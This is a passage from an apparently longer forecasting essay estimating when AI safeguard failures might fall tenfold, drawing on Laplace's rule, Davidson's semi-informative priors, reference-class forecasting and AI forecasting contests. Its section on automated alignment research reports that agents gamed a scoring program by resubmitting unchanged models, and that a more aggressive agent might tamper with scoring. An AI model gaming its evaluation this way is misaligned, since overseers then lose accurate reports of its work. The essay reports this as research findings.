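The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a similar problem. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession starts by treating every possible chance of success as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. After n years of failure, the chance of success next year is therefore

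1 / (n + 2)

and the chance of at least one success in the next k years is

k / (n + k + 1)

Manipulated images have been a known problem since 2013, and no general remedy has been found in the thirteen years since. Laplace's rule puts the probability of finding one at 1/15, or about 7 percent, in the next year and 5/19, or about 26 percent, within the next five years.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) explains why such figures are too high. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Laplace's rule implies that AI researchers had a 50 percent chance of building it in their first year of work and a 91 percent chance in their first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83 percent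 if each trial lasts two years and 99 percent if each lasts a month. Trial length matters less after a long record of failure. For the thirteen years without a remedy, switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the five-year chance only from 26 to 28 percent.

Davidson's semi-informative priors let the forecaster choose what Laplace fixed. They have four inputs: the date when serious work began, what counts as a trial, the chance of success in the first trial, and a number of "virtual successes", v, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. If the chance in the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures the chance in the next one is

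1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, the chance of success over the next k years is k / (N + n + k − 1), and the chance of success within the first N − 1 years is 50%. The table uses this formula to calculate the chance of a remedy in the next five years for three starting dates. Researchers were already studying attacks on spam filters in 2004, and ChatGPT made jailbreaks a public problem in late 2022.

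| Serious work began | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | First-year chance 1/50 | First-year chance 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 18% | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| 2013 | 26% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| 2022 | 50% | 8.6% | 1.6% |

The starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but very little under the other two. A forecaster who thought the problem very hard from the start wouldn't be surprised by a few more years of failure. Lowering v to 0.5 moderately reduces the estimate under Laplace's rule, from 26 percent to 15 percent.

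Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first-year chance. Davidson estimates it from several reference classes and combines the estimates by judgment. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientists eventually achieved, in a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. For AGI he settles on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and describes all his arguments for this range as fairly weak.

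Software remedies are a closer reference class for AI safeguards. If the median wait for a remedy were 27 years, as long as the wait for memory errors, the first-year chance would be 1/28 and the chance of a remedy in the next five years would be 11 percent. A lower first-year chance is more sensible because memory errors are a problem that somebody solved, so this forecast uses 1/50.

The forecast could also count research effort instead of calendar years. In Davidson's analysis, counting researchers or computing power raised the chance of AGI by 2036 two- to fourfold, because he expected both to grow quickly. If people do as much work on safeguards in the next five years as in the last thirteen, Laplace's rule applied to small units of work gives about an even chance of a remedy. But a full remedy may be impossible. Davidson put the probability that AGI is impossible at 10 to 20 percent,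 and the probability should be at least as high for a full remedy, since even people mislabel some manipulated pictures. These two considerations would change the forecast in opposite directions, and it doesn't adjust for either.

A remedy would take time to have an effect. If failures fell tenfold in six years once a remedy existed, as Android's memory errors did, the remedy would have to arrive by the end of 2030 to affect the 2036 forecast and by the end of 2040 to affect the 2046 forecast. If work started in 2013 with a 1/50 chance of producing a remedy in the first year, the probability is 6 percent for the first deadline and 18 percent for the second. Multiplying these by the level group's 40 percent weight adds about 2 points to the misuse forecast for 2036 and 7 points for 2046.

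| Chance that the failure rate is a tenth of its end-2026 level | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, per agent task | 3% | 21% | 43% | 63% | 2039 |
| Misuse, per dangerous request | 1% | 8% | 23% | 46% | 2049 |

### Whether automated research shortens the wait

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves, which no earlier technology could. The best evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In it, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and following instructions hidden in data.

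Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

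The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

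The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which may be the more useful finding for a forecast.

The improvements are also modest compared with a tenfold fall in failures, which would close 90 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues report the share of this gap that a method closes. In two runs on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent.

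In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full training. This suggests that automation could greatly reduce the effort needed for much of the present work, but it doesn't show that automated researchers can go beyond what developers already achieve.

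Three limits apply to safeguards in particular. The jailbreak tests used three fixed types of attack instead of adaptive ones. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases but warn that an agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring. Finally, the method needs a quick, reliable test. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so Chen and colleagues worry that safety could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

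Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more pessimistic about problems without such tests. They argue that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then wrongly believe they had made a system safe. The record of failures would appear to show rapid progress until the system was in wide use.

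Faster research also speeds up only one part of the process. If finding a fix takes up a share f of the time and automation makes that part k times as fast, the total time becomes

T × (1 − f + f/k)

If finding fixes takes a third of the time, and the rest goes on noticing failures, checking repairs in real use and getting customers to adopt them, then finding fixes ten times as fast shortens the total by 30 percent. Applying this reduction to every group would raise the chance of a tenfold fall in accidents by 2036 from 43 to 54 percent. The forecast leaves out this gain because the evidence for it comes from one study on small models, and AI also helps attackers and produces new models to repair. The Hong Kong paper's approach would require strong evidence for such an adjustment.

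### How well reference classes have worked elsewhere

Most of the evidence on reference class forecasting comes from construction. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, although American planners rarely used it. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared the two countries using 107 large transport projects.

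British projects exceeded their budgets by an average of 38 percent before the change and 5 percent afterwards. Their planners had aimed for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 62 percent of the projects did. The American planners, who used simulations instead, aimed for a 70 percent chance, and 53 percent of their projects stayed within budget.

The study has weaknesses. The "before" figure comes from an earlier government review of 50 public projects of several kinds, and Park could include only completed projects. Individual forecasts also remained poor, with British projects ranging from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over. The method corrected the average error but did not remove the uncertainty about any one project.

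Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions about reference class forecasting. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* found that the method did not make estimates more accurate. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting* (2025), reviewed 61 articles and describe the results as generally positive but mixed. The method works well only when the past cases closely resemble the new one. A broad class such as "roads" provides many cases that differ widely, while a narrow class may have too few to be reliable. Several studies in the review got better results by starting with an estimate from the reference class and updating it with evidence about the project.

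The review also describes the risk of being too cautious. In a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some that were worth building. A developer who delays a useful AI system because of a pessimistic base rate takes the same kind of risk.

This record supports the general approach more than the forecast for AI safeguards. Road planners can compare a new road with hundreds of finished ones, most of them built within a decade or so. The AI forecast relies on about a dozen technologies, none very similar to AI, and extends up to twenty years ahead.

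### One contest about AI, and the forecasts since

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest in which professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. Three measured capabilities: competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and recognising actions in videos. The fourth was the CIFAR-10 test of resistance to manipulated images.

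Mathematics scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected. The best score in 2021 was 6.9 percent, and they predicted 12.7 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50.3 percent. On academic knowledge they predicted 57 percent, and the result was about 68 percent. Video recognition also did somewhat better than forecast. Only resistance to manipulated images fell short of the prediction, which was 70.4 percent.

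One contest is very weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its safety. If progress on exactly one of four benchmarks was going to fall short of the forecast, that one would be the safety benchmark a quarter of the time by chance alone. The results also depended on the deadline, since researchers announced the 50.3 percent score on the day the forecasts closed. And CIFAR-10 measures only one narrow kind of robustness.

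Forecasters also learned from their mistakes. Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the 2023 result in mathematics fell at the 41st percentile of his new forecast and the result for academic knowledge at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the published predictions it checked had erred in the opposite direction, overestimating AI's advances, though people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish predictions.

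Later contests have covered safeguards only slightly. The most relevant is a survey of 421 people about AI in 2025, which the research group Epoch AI analysed with two partners. The median forecasts for most benchmarks were close, but respondents expected a score of 62 percent on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the best model reached 82 percent. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. These questions measured how dangerous models could be, not how well safeguards contained the danger. But if safeguards stay the same, forecasters who underestimate the danger will also underestimate the harm from each failure.

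Subject experts don't seem to forecast better than other skilled forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) did about equally well overall. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that nobody yet knows whether people who are accurate over one or two years are also accurate over five to eight.

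Overconfidence is the more consistent finding. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Readers were similarly overconfident on the other questions.

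A forecaster who takes this seriously could widen the distribution for each group by replacing 0.7 with 1. The chance that accidents fall tenfold by the end of 2028 would then rise from 3 to 7 percent. The chance by 2036 would stay at about 42 percent, and the chance by 2046 would fall from 63 to 59 percent. The wider distributions are probably better for decisions that depend on very fast progress.

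### Scoring the forecast and changing it

One way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 21 percent scores 0.62 if accidents fall tenfold by the end of 2031 and 0.04 if they don't. A forecast of 50 percent would score 0.25 either way. A single result is weak evidence of who forecast better, and waiting until 2046 for more results doesn't help anyone who has to decide now.

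Checking the trend early is more informative. Suppose agents cause 100 serious accidents over some large number of tasks in 2026, and somebody counts accidents over the same number of comparable tasks two years later. At a constant pace, the fast group's median implies about 40 accidents, the steady group's 68, the slow group's 83 and the level group's 100. Chance alone would typically move these counts by 6 to 10, and more if accidents cluster. A count of 95 would be strong evidence against the fast group, but telling the steady group from the slow one would take longer.

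Before seeing any results, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a serious failure, who counts the failures, and what happens if developers never publish their exposure. Without that exposure, nobody could score the forecast as stated. As a substitute, an independent team could repeat a test on each generation of models, with the same agent tasks every year and attackers who are free to design new attacks.

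The forecast for misuse should change most if a defence survives two years of attacks by skilled outsiders who know how it works. If that happened by the end of 2028 and the defence proved a real remedy, the level group would not stay level, and the chance of a tenfold fall by 2036 would rise from 23 percent to about 61 percent.

The figure to watch for accidents is how each new model compares at release with its repaired predecessor. If several in a row were more than twice as bad, it would be reasonable to move 20 points of weight from the fast group to the level group, which would cut the chance by 2036 from 43 to 26 percent. Longer gaps between releases would be a reason to move weight the other way if developers used the time for repairs. So would evidence that automated researchers had fixed a failure in a widely used model and that the fix had lasted through later training.

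A dramatic incident or a sudden run of disclosures shouldn't change the forecast until somebody has divided the failures by the exposure.
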